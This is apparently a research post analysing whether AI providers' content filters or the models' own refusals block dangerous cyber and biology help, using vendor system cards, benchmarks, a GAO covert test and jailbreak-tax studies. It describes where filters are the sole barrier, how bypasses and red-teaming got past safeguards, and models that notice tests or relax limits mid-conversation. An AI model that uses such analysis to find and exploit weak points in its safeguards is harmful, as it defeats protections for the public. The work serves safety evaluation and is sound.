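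e is still the chance that a request passes the filter, m is how often the stronger model gives a useful answer to a request that reaches it, and f is the same rate for the fallback model. Full bypass raises the user's overall rate of useful answers to m, a gain of (1 − e) × (m − f).

If a filter let through 1 request in 20, a user would succeed on the Firefox test 12.8% of the time with the filter working and 88.4% with it bypassed. On CyberGym, the figures would be 78.4% and 83.8%. A bypass would therefore be serious for exploit writing but make little difference for reproducing known flaws.

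What happens to a flagged request also depends on where the user sends it. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers it automatically. When programmers connect to the model directly, the request is blocked by default, with a stated reason, but they can turn on the same fallback. They can also send a blocked request to Opus 4.8 themselves, which reduces the practical difference between the two routes.

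Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards, but they are weaker than Fable's. Anthropic built an automated attacker from a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7 and gave it short offensive tasks that models around the level of Opus 4.6 or 4.7 can usually do. The attacker completed 57% of the tasks through Opus 4.8 with its default safeguards and 5% through Fable 5. Anthropic seems to have counted a flagged Fable request as a failure, with no help from the fallback. An attacker with one of these simple tasks would do better to use Opus 4.8, so Fable's filter adds little protection against such tasks.

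Treating Fable as equivalent to Opus 4.8 could also understate what a user can get from it. On ExploitBench, Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after the stronger model had worked for an average of 27 turns out of a budget of 300. If a user keeps that work and the fallback model continues from it, the two models together might do better than Opus 4.8 alone. A score for Fable with its fallback running would show whether they do.

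### What the filters read and who can avoid them

Fable's cyber filter has two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations, screens all traffic. If the probe flags something, a separate language model examines it, and the filter uses both results to determine whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained the second stage on examples of harmful exchanges, with extra weight on long tasks that involve tool use.

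The biology filter also checks both sides of the conversation. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers that detect when someone asks for a restricted task or when Fable produces harmful output. Both the biology and cybersecurity filters are therefore exchange classifiers. In cybersecurity, a full bypass removes the checks on both the request and the answer, leaving the model's refusals and any account-level measures Anthropic takes as the remaining safeguards.

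Fable has two sets of classifiers for biology and chemistry. The older set, which Anthropic has put on all its recent frontier models, including Opus 4.8, blocks harmful use. The newer set covers a wider area, including advanced research with legitimate uses, and routes these requests to an Opus model. If a bypass defeats only the newer set, the older one may still stop a request for help with a weapon.

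Fable has two further classifiers that have less to do with public safety in the usual sense. One detects distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. The other detects work on building frontier AI models, such as designing specialised chips. In the launch announcement, Anthropic said that Fable's safeguards would trigger in under 5% of sessions on average, and that it had tuned them strictly enough to catch some harmless requests so that it could release the model sooner.

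Some customers use models without the strictest filters. Anthropic first released Mythos 5 to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software. By September, according to the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic was relaxing the biology safeguards for vetted life scientists and planned to do the same in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that organisations could get relaxed safeguards in either field if they applied and passed verification.

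Vetting takes the filter's place for these users, so somebody who stole a vetted user's account could reach the capability without having to defeat Fable's filter. Anthropic also offers narrower access through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and suggests fixes for a person to review. It runs on Mythos and is open to all of the company's enterprise customers, who benefit from the model's skill at finding flaws but can't ask it for whatever they like.

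### What Mythos refuses by itself

Mythos 5 rarely refuses to write an exploit, at least in the Firefox test. It produced a full working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts, so it refused at most 29 times. In the original formula, c × q is 0.884, so c is at least 0.884. The model would therefore rarely refuse a Fable user who got past the filter.

Mythos 5 did, however, refuse most openly malicious requests when Anthropic tested it without Fable's classifiers. Anthropic gave the model the tools of a programming agent and ran 61 prompts that broke Anthropic's rules, ten times each. These included requests for malware, for code to knock websites offline and for software to monitor people without their consent. Mythos 5 refused 90.25% of the time, compared with 95.24% for Opus 4.8. On another 61 prompts about permitted security work, such as testing a website for weaknesses, Mythos 5 helped 99.64%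 of the time.

So the filter is a second barrier to the openly malicious requests, after the model's own refusals. The model still complied in 9.75% of runs, or about 60 of 610. The average doesn't show whether those were six prompts that worked every time or a larger number that worked occasionally. In the first case, an attacker would have a few reliable prompts, and in the second, they could succeed by retrying.

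A model can refuse to write malware but still write exploits, because exploits have an accepted use in defence. Security teams write them to prove that a flaw is real and needs fixing.

The Firefox test is arguably an artificial exercise, and Mythos 5 might refuse a request that showed signs of a real victim. The filter would then not be the only barrier to attacks on a named target. But such refusals would do little to stop a user from getting the exploit itself, which the user can request before choosing a target.

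A broader test suggests that the filters do little outside the subjects they target. Anthropic sent Fable 5 and Mythos 5 harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without a system prompt, Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 96.94% and Mythos 5 to 97.09%, a difference well within the margin of error. Fable's classifiers don't target most of those areas, and Opus 4.8, which takes over when they fire, scores about the same. The model's own behaviour therefore accounts for nearly all of the result.

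#### Influence campaigns

Influence campaigns are one of the areas where refusals are the main safeguard against misuse. Anthropic tested helpful-only versions of its models in two simulated operations, one to discourage people from voting for a candidate and the other to inflame social divisions. The simulation gave the models social media tools and included obstacles such as moderators. The helpful-only Mythos 5 met 67.1% of the success criteria in the first operation and 46.8% in the second. The fully trained models refused essentially from the first turn.

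The model has a good part of the capability needed for influence campaigns but is trained to refuse to use it. None of Fable's new classifiers targets these campaigns, so a failure of those classifiers should change very little. A fallback would also be a poor safeguard, because the helpful-only Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos 5 in both scenarios.

Mythos 5 refuses some related tasks less consistently. When given control of a computer, it refused 85.71% of 112 harmful tasks involving surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse, and it sometimes agreed to compile information about individuals. Users can probably already get whatever help it agrees to give in these areas while Fable's new filters are working normally.

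### Why biology has no single answer

Anthropic sets two thresholds for biological and chemical risk. The first covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. The second covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached the first threshold. It judges that the model falls short of the second, but says this is much less clear than it was for earlier models.

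#### Known weapons

The model has relevant skills. It scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long virology tasks, which involve planning how to obtain a pathogen. Anthropic treats scores above 0.80 on these tasks as notable. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems, the model scored 0.56, while human experts averaged 0.221.

Anthropic used a helpful-only version here because refusals lower the scores. This implies that the deployed Mythos refuses at least some requests of this kind, and that Fable's filters are therefore a second barrier to them. The experiment on test awareness gives this some support, because Mythos 5 still rarely helped with such weapons. But scores from a helpful-only model don't show how often the deployed model refuses. A bypass is much less useful if the deployed model refuses nine requests in ten than if it refuses one in three.

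The chemistry evidence also comes from the helpful-only version, so it has the same limitation. Expert testers thought the model's help was at or near specialist level in a few areas, including choosing between candidate agents. In a separate trial, Anthropic compared seven chemists who used the model with three who had only the internet, and found that the model gave a significant benefit. But it made arithmetic errors, and its plans ran into physical production problems that it couldn't solve.

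#### Research with legitimate uses

Anthropic could use the final Mythos 5 for advanced research because refusals did not limit it. In one task, the model received measurements for a set of RNA sequences and had to predict the properties of others and design better ones. Its average prediction score was above the 90th percentile of 57 skilled human participants, and one of its designs beat the best human result. In another task, it predicted whether altered shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly, and it did this better than any other model tested.

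A two-day exercise gave the strongest sign of the higher-level capability. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models and had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists outperformed all three with plant-disease specialists. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

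For this sort of research, refusals offer no real protection, so Fable's filter is the only barrier to the stronger model's help. But the tasks were harmless or protective, and Mythos might well refuse to apply the same skills to making a pathogen more dangerous. The evidence shows that bypassing the filter would give an attacker access to the general research skill. Whether the attacker could also get the model to apply that skill to weapons depends on how much of their purpose they have to reveal.

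#### How much weaker is the fallback?

In June, biology requests that triggered the newer classifiers went to Opus 4.8, which scored 0.47 on the virology test, compared with 0.56 for Mythos 5. The experts averaged 0.221, so even users who didn't bypass the filter got a model that scored more than twice as high as the experts. By August, the fallback for biology was Opus 5, which was about equal to Mythos 5 on this test, scoring 0.59 to Mythos 5's 0.56 on one version and 0.55 to its 0.59 on a later one.

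Sending a request to Opus 5 therefore withholds almost no practical virology knowledge by itself, so the protection has to come from Opus 5's refusals and filters. Anthropic maintains that Opus 5 is less capable than Fable in biology and can't help a malicious user as much. That could be true of longer projects even if it isn't of individual questions.

The newest versions provide some evidence for this. Thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that graders estimated the work teams did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the model remains below the second biology threshold, but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what score would have crossed it. Without a clear threshold, it is also hard to say whether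 the filter's fallback model is below it.

### The August 2026 biology revision

When Fable 5 launched, its filter blocked almost all biology requests. Anthropic chose this so it could release the model for other work while it improved the filter, which was still crude. Anthropic says the filter has a safety margin, meaning it also blocks requests that are very likely harmless but close to dangerous ones. At launch, this margin covered much of ordinary biology, including questions from patients and students.

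To narrow the filter, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, a set of written rules on what to allow and what to restrict. The company consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Fable now answers more questions about laboratory results, symptoms and basic biology, and gives clinicians more help. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

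The underlying model did not change when biology fallbacks dropped 85%, so a full bypass would have exposed the same capabilities in August as in June. The revision could, however, have changed e, the chance that a dangerous request gets through. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful material and on research with both good and bad uses. Published miss rates from before and after the change would be more informative, because a filter can reduce false alarms by becoming less sensitive.

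Medical research is a good reason to accept some imprecision in where a filter draws the line, because it often involves dangerous material. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that blocks every mention of toxins would obstruct this kind of work, and one that tries to judge the user's purpose would have to trust the user's description of it.

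### Do the newer versions depend on the filter more?

Mythos 5.1 can still write exploits when its content filter is bypassed. In Anthropic's September tests, it produced full Firefox exploits in 245 of 250 attempts (98.0%), compared with 52.4% for Opus 5 and 8.8% for the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 as the fallback for cyber requests, even though it had already moved biology requests to Opus 5. With Opus 4.8 as the fallback, the filter lowers the success rate on this test by 89 percentage points. With Opus 5, it would lower it by 46.

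The three models, however, are about equally good at finding flaws. On OSS-Fuzz, Mythos 5.1 found at least a crash on 78.7% of targets, Mythos 5 on 80.0% and Opus 5 on 79.4%. A filter that sent this work from one of these models to another would withhold no measurable capability. Anthropic's decision to leave source-code searches unfiltered in Fable 5.1 therefore probably does little harm to security. The company still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, because attackers are more often the ones who have the finished software but not its source code.

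The model's own refusals became slightly less reliable at the same time. Without a system prompt or extra safeguards, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests across the 16 policy areas, down from about 97% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Most of the decline relative to Opus 5 came from advice about illegal drugs, which has little to do with the cyber and biology filters. But Mythos 5.1 also did worse than Mythos 5 in longer conversations about biological weapons, and reviewers noticed it sometimes relaxing limits it had already set.

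If that pattern is real, the second barrier in biology has weakened while the capability behind it has stayed the same or grown. The system prompt on Anthropic's chat site offset much of the loss, raising the overall harmless rate to 99.53%. Without that prompt, the filters have to block the harmful responses it would have prevented.

The November release, Fable 5.2, also blocked fewer requests. Help Net Security reports a drop of about 55% from Fable 5.1 in early testing, with cyber blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. The filter still covers exploit generation, penetration testing and most biology research. Anthropic says the filter is as robust as before.

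On a test of 1,829 published software flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, rediscovered 81.3%. This difference is again modest, but it is weak evidence about exploit writing, where Mythos and the fallback differed much more. Both 5.2 versions also voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, so their refusals in tests may be less reliable evidence of how they treat real users.

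### How OpenAI and xAI divide the work

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra goes from 2.4% to 92% on exploit tasks under vetted access, an even larger difference than the one between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on the Firefox test. But this jump combines the effects of filters and refusals. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, but those requests differed from the exploit tasks, so the figure doesn't show how much of the jump is due to refusals. A model can have a high refusal rate on malicious requests and still write exploits, as Mythos 5 does, with a refusal rate of nine in ten and a success rate nearly as high on exploits. Astra's filter could therefore be the only barrier to exploit writing or a second one in addition to refusals.

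Astra's refusals on OpenAI's 60-question biology test probably hid some of the model's knowledge. The refusals don't show how it would respond to a user who openly wants a weapon, and the questions were too limited to establish whether it could support a whole project.

xAI made a different choice with Grok 4, which is useful as a historical comparison. In its August 2025 model card, xAI reported that Grok 4 without safeguards beat human experts on two biology tests. One was the Virology Capabilities Test and the other was BioLP-Bench, which asks a model to find mistakes in laboratory instructions. With safeguards, it reported that the model complied with almost no harmful requests. xAI nevertheless added filters for biology and chemistry, and left cybersecurity to its refusal policy.

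If the near-zero compliance came from the model alone, the filters would be a second barrier. If the filters were running during the measurement, they could have produced much of the result, and the model behind them might be much more willing to help. For cybersecurity, however, xAI had no dedicated filter to bypass, so any attack that the model was able and willing to assist with was already reachable.

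| Model | Capability | Role of the filter | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Writing exploits | Sole barrier | Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of Firefox attempts |
| Claude Fable 5 | Openly malicious cyber requests | Second barrier | Mythos 5 refused 90.25% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Advanced biology research | Sole barrier to the stronger model, on harmless tasks | Refusals did not hold back the final Mythos 5 |
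| Claude Fable 5 | Known biological and chemical weapons | Probably a second barrier | Refusals lowered scores enough for Anthropic to use a helpful-only version |
| Claude Fable 5 | Influence campaigns | Neither | The trained model refused from the first turn |
| GPT-6 Astra | Writing exploits | Second or sole barrier | 2.4% with standard safeguards, 92% with vetted access |
| GPT-6 Astra | Biology | Undetermined | The model refused some questions and answered most |
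| Grok 4 | Biology and chemistry | Second barrier if the model alone produced the refusals | Above experts without safeguards, almost no compliance with them |
| Grok 4 | Cybersecurity | Neither | xAI relied on refusals |

Anthropic's two sole-barrier entries share a cause. Anthropic sells the same weights to the public as Fable and to vetted specialists as Mythos, and the specialists pay for a model that will write exploits or help with advanced biology. If Anthropic trained the model to refuse those requests, it would refuse the specialists too. Relying on the filter lets Anthropic serve both groups with one model, but the model then has no trained refusal behind the filter for the tasks where it is most useful.

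One way around this may be a stricter refusal boundary like the one OpenAI can switch on for some Astra accounts, which in principle lets one set of weights refuse a stranger's request and accept the same request from a known defender. If Fable had a similar boundary, switched on for everyone outside the verification programmes, the filter would no longer be the only barrier. The boundary would have to be reliable in long tasks, where Mythos 5.1 sometimes abandons limits it has set, and withstand the same attempts that had just defeated the filter.

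## Can an outsider tell whether the filter or the model refused?

An outside tester can usually tell when a provider's filter has blocked a request, because the provider returns a particular code or a fixed message. But the tester can't tell how the model would have responded without the filter. Often an outsider can only give a range for how often the model would refuse if the filter failed, and that range is wider the more the filter blocks.

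### How testers recognise a filter block

When programmers connect directly to a model, each reply includes a stop code, a short label for why the output ended. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, searched the full log of every test run for signs of a filter block. For Anthropic's models, the sign was the stop code "refusal". For OpenAI's, it was a message about "limited access to this content", and for xAI's, the sentence "Content violates usage guidelines". If a log had none of these signs, they used another language model to classify whether the tested model had declined.

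Model refusals are harder to count than filter blocks because their wording varies and some are only partial. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) had three language models vote on each answer, and all three agreed about 96% of the time. They counted an answer as a refusal if it gave only general information instead of what the user asked for, or if it was blank and there was no reasoning to read. However, a blank answer doesn't show which layer produced it. Jin and colleagues had the same problem with the 17% of Claude Opus 4.8's answers that were blank.

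An outsider can't tell from a block which filter caused it. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* explains that providers may use input filters, output filters and probes of the model's activations, all of which produce the same kind of block for an outsider. LatchBio is a biology software company whose staff helped write BioSecBench-Refusal.

A block by an input filter doesn't show how the model would have responded. When an exchange classifier stops an answer, it has probably detected something harmful in it, which suggests that the model was complying. A tester who can't tell the two kinds of block apart has to treat the model's response as unknown in both cases.

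On long tasks, an outsider can get a partial clue from the log by checking how much work the model did before the block. Fable 5's safeguards stopped it after an average of 27 turns on ExploitBench, so the model had clearly started on the task. A block on the first request is much less informative.

Outsiders can study a filter separately by running it without a model, if the filter is free to download. LatchBio tested six such filters on 33 tasks with hidden biological hazards and 40 routine research tasks. Llama Guard 4 caught the most hazards, 76%, but also flagged 55% of the routine tasks. These results don't carry over to the private filters that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

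Even a refusal in the model's own words may depend on another safeguard, such as the stricter boundary that OpenAI can switch on for some Astra accounts. A tester who sends hundreds of dangerous-looking requests could well trigger it and then record refusals that an ordinary user wouldn't get.

### How much a filter block can hide

Wintermute and colleagues released BioSecBench-Refusal in July 2026. It has 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 tasks that conceal a hazard, usually in an attached file. In one concealed-hazard task, a user asks for help producing a protein, and only the attached sequence shows that it is a toxin. In one routine task, a user wants small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom. The researchers tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, with three runs per task.

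In most combinations, filters issued more of the refusals than models did. Total refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the concealed hazards. Wintermute and colleagues attribute this to surface wording, because the routine tasks contain words such as "pathogen" that are mostly absent from the concealed hazards.

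In tests of GPT-5.5, the filter limited what a tester could learn about the model's own refusals. Of all attempts at routine tasks, the filter blocked 40% and the model refused another 4%. Without the filter, the model would presumably still refuse that 4%, but we don't know how many of the blocked attempts it would also refuse. Its refusal rate could therefore be anywhere from 4% to 44%.

More generally, if the filter blocks a share b of all requests and the model refuses a share m:

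m ≤ refusal rate without the filter ≤ m + b

This is a bound, not an estimate, so the test gives no reason to prefer the middle of the range to either end. The range is as wide as b, so a filter that blocks everything leaves a range from 0% to 100%.

GPT-5.5 refused 4 of every 60 attempts that got past the filter, or about 7%. It might have refused blocked attempts at a different rate, because filters don't block at random. If the model tends to refuse the same alarming wording that triggers the filter, its overall refusal rate would be higher than 7%. The upper limit on that rate is also slightly uncertain, because about 10% of runs across the whole study produced no usable output and the researchers counted those as not blocked.

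The model's refusal rate also depends on what the tester asks it to do. In a second experiment, Wintermute and colleagues asked models to judge whether each task should be accepted, without doing it. With one type of agent software, GPT-5.5 rejected 20% of the routine tasks and the filter again blocked 40%, so the possible range for the model's own refusal rate moved to 20–60%. A model that rejects a task when asked to review it may still do the same task for an ordinary user.

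These routine tasks are legitimate research, so a rate near 4% would be good for biologists and wouldn't show that a dangerous capability was reachable. The concealed hazards bear more directly on that question. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 13% of them when asked to do the work, and 14.5–19.6% when asked to judge it. Wintermute and colleagues call these figures preliminary because few runs got past the filters to the models. A concealed hazard that gets past both the filter and the model is already reachable without a bypass.

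#### Narrowing the range with a second product

Refusals also make capability scores uncertain. Astra refused some questions on OpenAI's 60-question biology test, so its score could be anywhere from 63% to 90%. In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as Astra but a different limit on what it will answer.

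GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions, compared with 29.2% for Astra. It scored 78.3%, or 85.0% with refusals counted as correct. This range is only about 7 points wide and lies within Astra's, so Astra could probably have correctly answered many of the questions it refused. Outsiders can't change which questions a model refuses, but they can learn something by comparing two products that share weights.

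### Gemini 3.1 Pro before and after a filter

Providers sometimes add a filter after outsiders have tested the model. This seems to have happened with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro between two runs of BioTIER, a benchmark from SecureBio. BioTIER has 398 high-risk biology prompts that a model should refuse for general users, and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. Of the high-risk prompts, 249 concern potentially catastrophic topics and 149 dual-use research that verified scientists may need. Marshall and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on 52 models. Refusal rates on the high-risk prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

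On 2 July 2026, they repeated the test on four models with the same prompts and grading.

| Model | High-risk prompts refused, May | High-risk prompts refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

None of Gemini's refusals in May were filter blocks, but nearly all of them were in July. The share of the harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points, so the new filter seems to have been fairly well targeted.

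The May run was in effect an accidental test of the model without the filter. The model refused 45.5% of the high-risk prompts by itself and answered the rest. If the model hasn't changed since, a full bypass of the new filter would raise the share of prompts answered from 26.5% to 54.5%, and the model would still refuse the other 45.5%. On that assumption, the filter is the only barrier for about 28% of the prompts, or roughly 110 of the 398.

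The July results alone show only that the model's own refusal rate was between about 0% and 73.5%. The May run gives a more precise figure, but only if the model was the same in July, and there are reasons to doubt that.

One reason is that the model accounted for almost none of the refusals left in July. If its refusals were independent of the filter's, it would have accounted for about 30% of them. The filter would have to block about 51% of prompts, and the model would refuse 45.5% of the rest, to bring the total to 73.5%.

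The filter may catch nearly everything the model would refuse, and much more, which is plausible if both respond to the same topics. Google could also have changed the system so that the model's own refusals now return a filter code, or made the model more willing to answer once the filter was in place. In that last case, a bypass could expose more than users could get in May.

GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 also changed substantially within weeks while keeping the same names, so a model's name is poor evidence that the system is unchanged. Marshall and colleagues attribute Gemini's improvement to safeguard changes after release, which is consistent with the model itself being unchanged but doesn't prove it. I would be more confident in the May figure if someone with access to the July model had tested it again without the filter.

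BioTIER also measures only whether a model provides the substance of what was requested, not whether the answer is correct or useful. The 54.5% is therefore a compliance rate (c in the formula for a useful answer) and does not measure capability. AI companies paid part of the benchmark's development costs, though Marshall and colleagues say funders had no role in its design or analysis.

The averages also hide one theme on which neither the filter nor the model refuses much. Marshall and colleagues, who leave the theme unnamed for safety, found that most of the 52 models answered all 12 prompts on it. Even Claude Opus 4.8, which refused about 95% of the high-risk prompts overall, answered 10 of the 12. Bypassing its filter could make little difference on this theme, since a user can already get most of the answers.

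### The same weights through different routes

A test result also depends on how the tester reaches the model. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) call this the access path in *RefusalBench*. It includes the model's training and any instructions and filters the provider adds on that route. In May 2026, the researchers, from the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, sent 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models. Each set of three prompts gave the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or protein from a more tightly controlled organism.

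| Protein in the prompt | Refused by Anthropic's four models | Refused by other providers' models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless human protein | 43.8% | 12.9% |
| Borderline | 93.1% | 16.5% |
| Dual-use | 100.0% | 25.2% |

After adjusting for task and risk level, Weidener and colleagues found that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high with Anthropic's models. The 95% confidence interval is about 6 to 78 after allowing for the small number of models. They couldn't separate the effect of the model's training from that of filtering, so they attribute the difference to the access path and not to the weights alone.

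There is good evidence that filters caused some of the refusals. Weidener and colleagues also sent each model 15 openly harmful prompts, five times each. Anthropic's four models refused all 300 attempts, and every refusal came back as a filter block. On the main set of prompts, 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals carried the same reason code, "safety policy". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers automatically gave that code to responses blocked by a cloud host's filter.

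The researchers also changed the system prompt, which could affect the model's behaviour but might not affect a separate filter. Across four versions, refusal rates for three models from other providers varied by 27 to 87 percentage points. For two Anthropic models, they varied by at most 7 points, and refusal rates for borderline and dual-use prompts stayed at 100%. Either a filter that ignores the system prompt or a model with very consistent refusal training would produce this pattern, so the experiment doesn't settle which it was.

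The same uncertainty affects comparisons between versions. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of the harmless prompts and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. Anthropic may have trained the newer model to refuse more, or it may have put a stricter filter in front of it. Only the first change would still protect against misuse if someone fully bypassed the filter, though the extra refusals here mostly obstructed harmless research.

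RefusalBench also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in May. The model refused 96% of attempts at the openly harmful prompts but only 17% of attempts at the dual-use ones, and it gave partial help on another 64% of the dual-use attempts. This roughly matches BioTIER's May results, which suggest that the model refuses blatant requests but helps with many less obvious ones.

The table below applies the bound to the results so far.

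| Test | Filter blocks | Model refusals | Possible refusal rate without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, technical chemistry and biology questions (Jin and colleagues) | 17%, inferred from blank answers | 1% | 1–18% |
| GPT-5.5, doing routine biology tasks | 40% | 4% | 4–44% |
| GPT-5.5, judging routine biology tasks | 40% | 20% | 20–60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, high-risk biology prompts | Nearly 73.5% | Almost none | About 0–73.5% |
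| Claude Opus 4.7, 15 openly harmful prompts | 100% | None | 0–100% |

Claude Opus 4.7 has the best safety result in the table, but we can learn the least about the model from it. Without the filter, the model might refuse all of those prompts or none of them. Testing all four combinations, with the filter on or off and the model's refusals on or off, would remove this uncertainty.

### Does Grok 4.6 refuse by itself?

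xAI's Grok 4.6 may be an exception to the pattern of filters doing most of the refusing. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that it refused 59.2% of the concealed hazards in BioSecBench-Refusal and completed 64.8% of the routine tasks. No other model that LatchBio tested scored above 50% on both. LatchBio says that nearly all of Grok's refusals came from the model, whichever agent software it used.

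If so, b is close to zero on these tasks and the bound is narrow. With the filter bypassed, the model would still refuse nearly 59% of the concealed hazards. The other 41% or so already get through with the filter on.

LatchBio's examples make the claim more credible. In one, the model detected that an attached file didn't match the harmless purpose in the request, and refused to continue. In others, it identified a virus in a mislabelled file and viral genomes that the testers had split into fragments. A filter that reacts only to alarming words would probably miss these cases.

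But this benchmark is a poor test of how much Grok relies on its filter, because the hazards are concealed and give a text filter little to detect. xAI says it also deploys safeguards to reject harmful requests before they reach the model. xAI (2026) reported that an input filter for the earlier Grok 4.20 refused almost all direct requests for restricted biological and chemical knowledge. If Grok 4.6 has a similar filter, that filter could still account for most refusals of direct requests, and the model's own response to those requests would be unknown.

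The result also applies to only one version of the model. LatchBio found a significant improvement over versions of Grok 4.6 it had tested before, so a customer using a model with the same name a few weeks earlier could have had quite different protection.

LatchBio may also have a commercial interest. xAI calls the analysis independent, but LatchBio's *Latch Biosecurity* advertises audits and red-teaming (adversarial testing) to frontier AI developers. LatchBio also says in a job advertisement, *Research Partnerships Lead*, that it works with "many frontier labs". Neither company says in its announcement of the Grok results whether xAI is a customer. The finding may still be right, but outsiders would have trouble checking it because LatchBio and its partners restrict access to the full set of tasks.

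### What the government's covert tests leave unknown

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling their developers. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, investigators randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about a mass-casualty attack with explosives and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. They obtained usable information from all four in less than 12 hours of testing each. GAO published its report on 18 November.

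Safeguards on every platform refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got around them. GAO consulted experts and judged the resulting plans "largely viable". The plans did contain mistakes, and IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* mentions inaccurate maps and overlooked physical barriers.

This end-to-end test measured whether a determined user could get through the whole system. It is strong evidence that the safeguards of the time could fail together. In the formula for a useful answer, it shows that the product of the factors was above zero on each platform, but it doesn't show the value of each factor.

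The published findings don't identify which platform produced which result, and GAO sensibly withheld its prompts and methods so that others couldn't copy them. Readers therefore can't tell whether a filter missed the requests, whether one even covered the subject, or how much the models' own refusals slowed the investigators down. If those refusals were the main obstacle, switching off the filters might have changed very little.

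When two companies removed parts of the chat histories, GAO's investigators also couldn't tell whether this was a safety measure or an error. Another company suspended an account only after the testing had ended, which would have been too late to stop the user from getting the information.

It's also unclear how much the chatbots contributed to the plans. The investigators combined the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI objected that the report didn't consistently separate the three. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO accepted that comparing the two under controlled conditions would have value, but it had not set out to measure whether chatbots make planning faster.

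FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports only one test per model. One success in one test is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The scenarios also differed, so the platforms can't be ranked.

In a reply quoted in Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*, OpenAI said that GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT and that safety had improved considerably since. The company took the requests behind 325 of the responses and replayed them on GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often and gave safer alternatives. But a real attacker would change their approach after a refusal, which a replay can't capture. Astra also has a newer model and newer safeguards than the version GAO tested, so the replay doesn't show how many of the extra refusals would remain if its filter failed.

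## Does the capability survive a real bypass as well as a switched-off filter?

When an evaluator switches off a filter, the model receives the request exactly as the user wrote it. A real bypass often has to change the request to get it past the filter, and the model may then understand it less well and give a worse answer. For a strong model answering a single question, the loss in quality is usually small, and with the best method tested it is close to zero. The loss may be much larger on long tasks, but there is little evidence on this.

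Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave the loss its name. The jailbreak tax is the percentage drop from the model's baseline accuracy:

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy under the bypass) ÷ baseline accuracy

For example, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. The model answered 64.6% correctly without a bypass and an average of 39.1% under 28 bypass methods. The tax is the 25.5-point drop divided by 64.6, or 39%. The real loss of ability is probably larger, because guessing would get about 25% of these four-option questions right. Counting only the points above 25%, the model fell from 39.6 to 14.1, a loss of 64%.

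A successful bypass sets e to 1 in the formula for a useful answer, just as a test with the filter off does. But the bypass also multiplies q, the chance of a correct and useful answer, by (1 − tax), and it can change c, the chance that the model complies.

### Early studies found large losses

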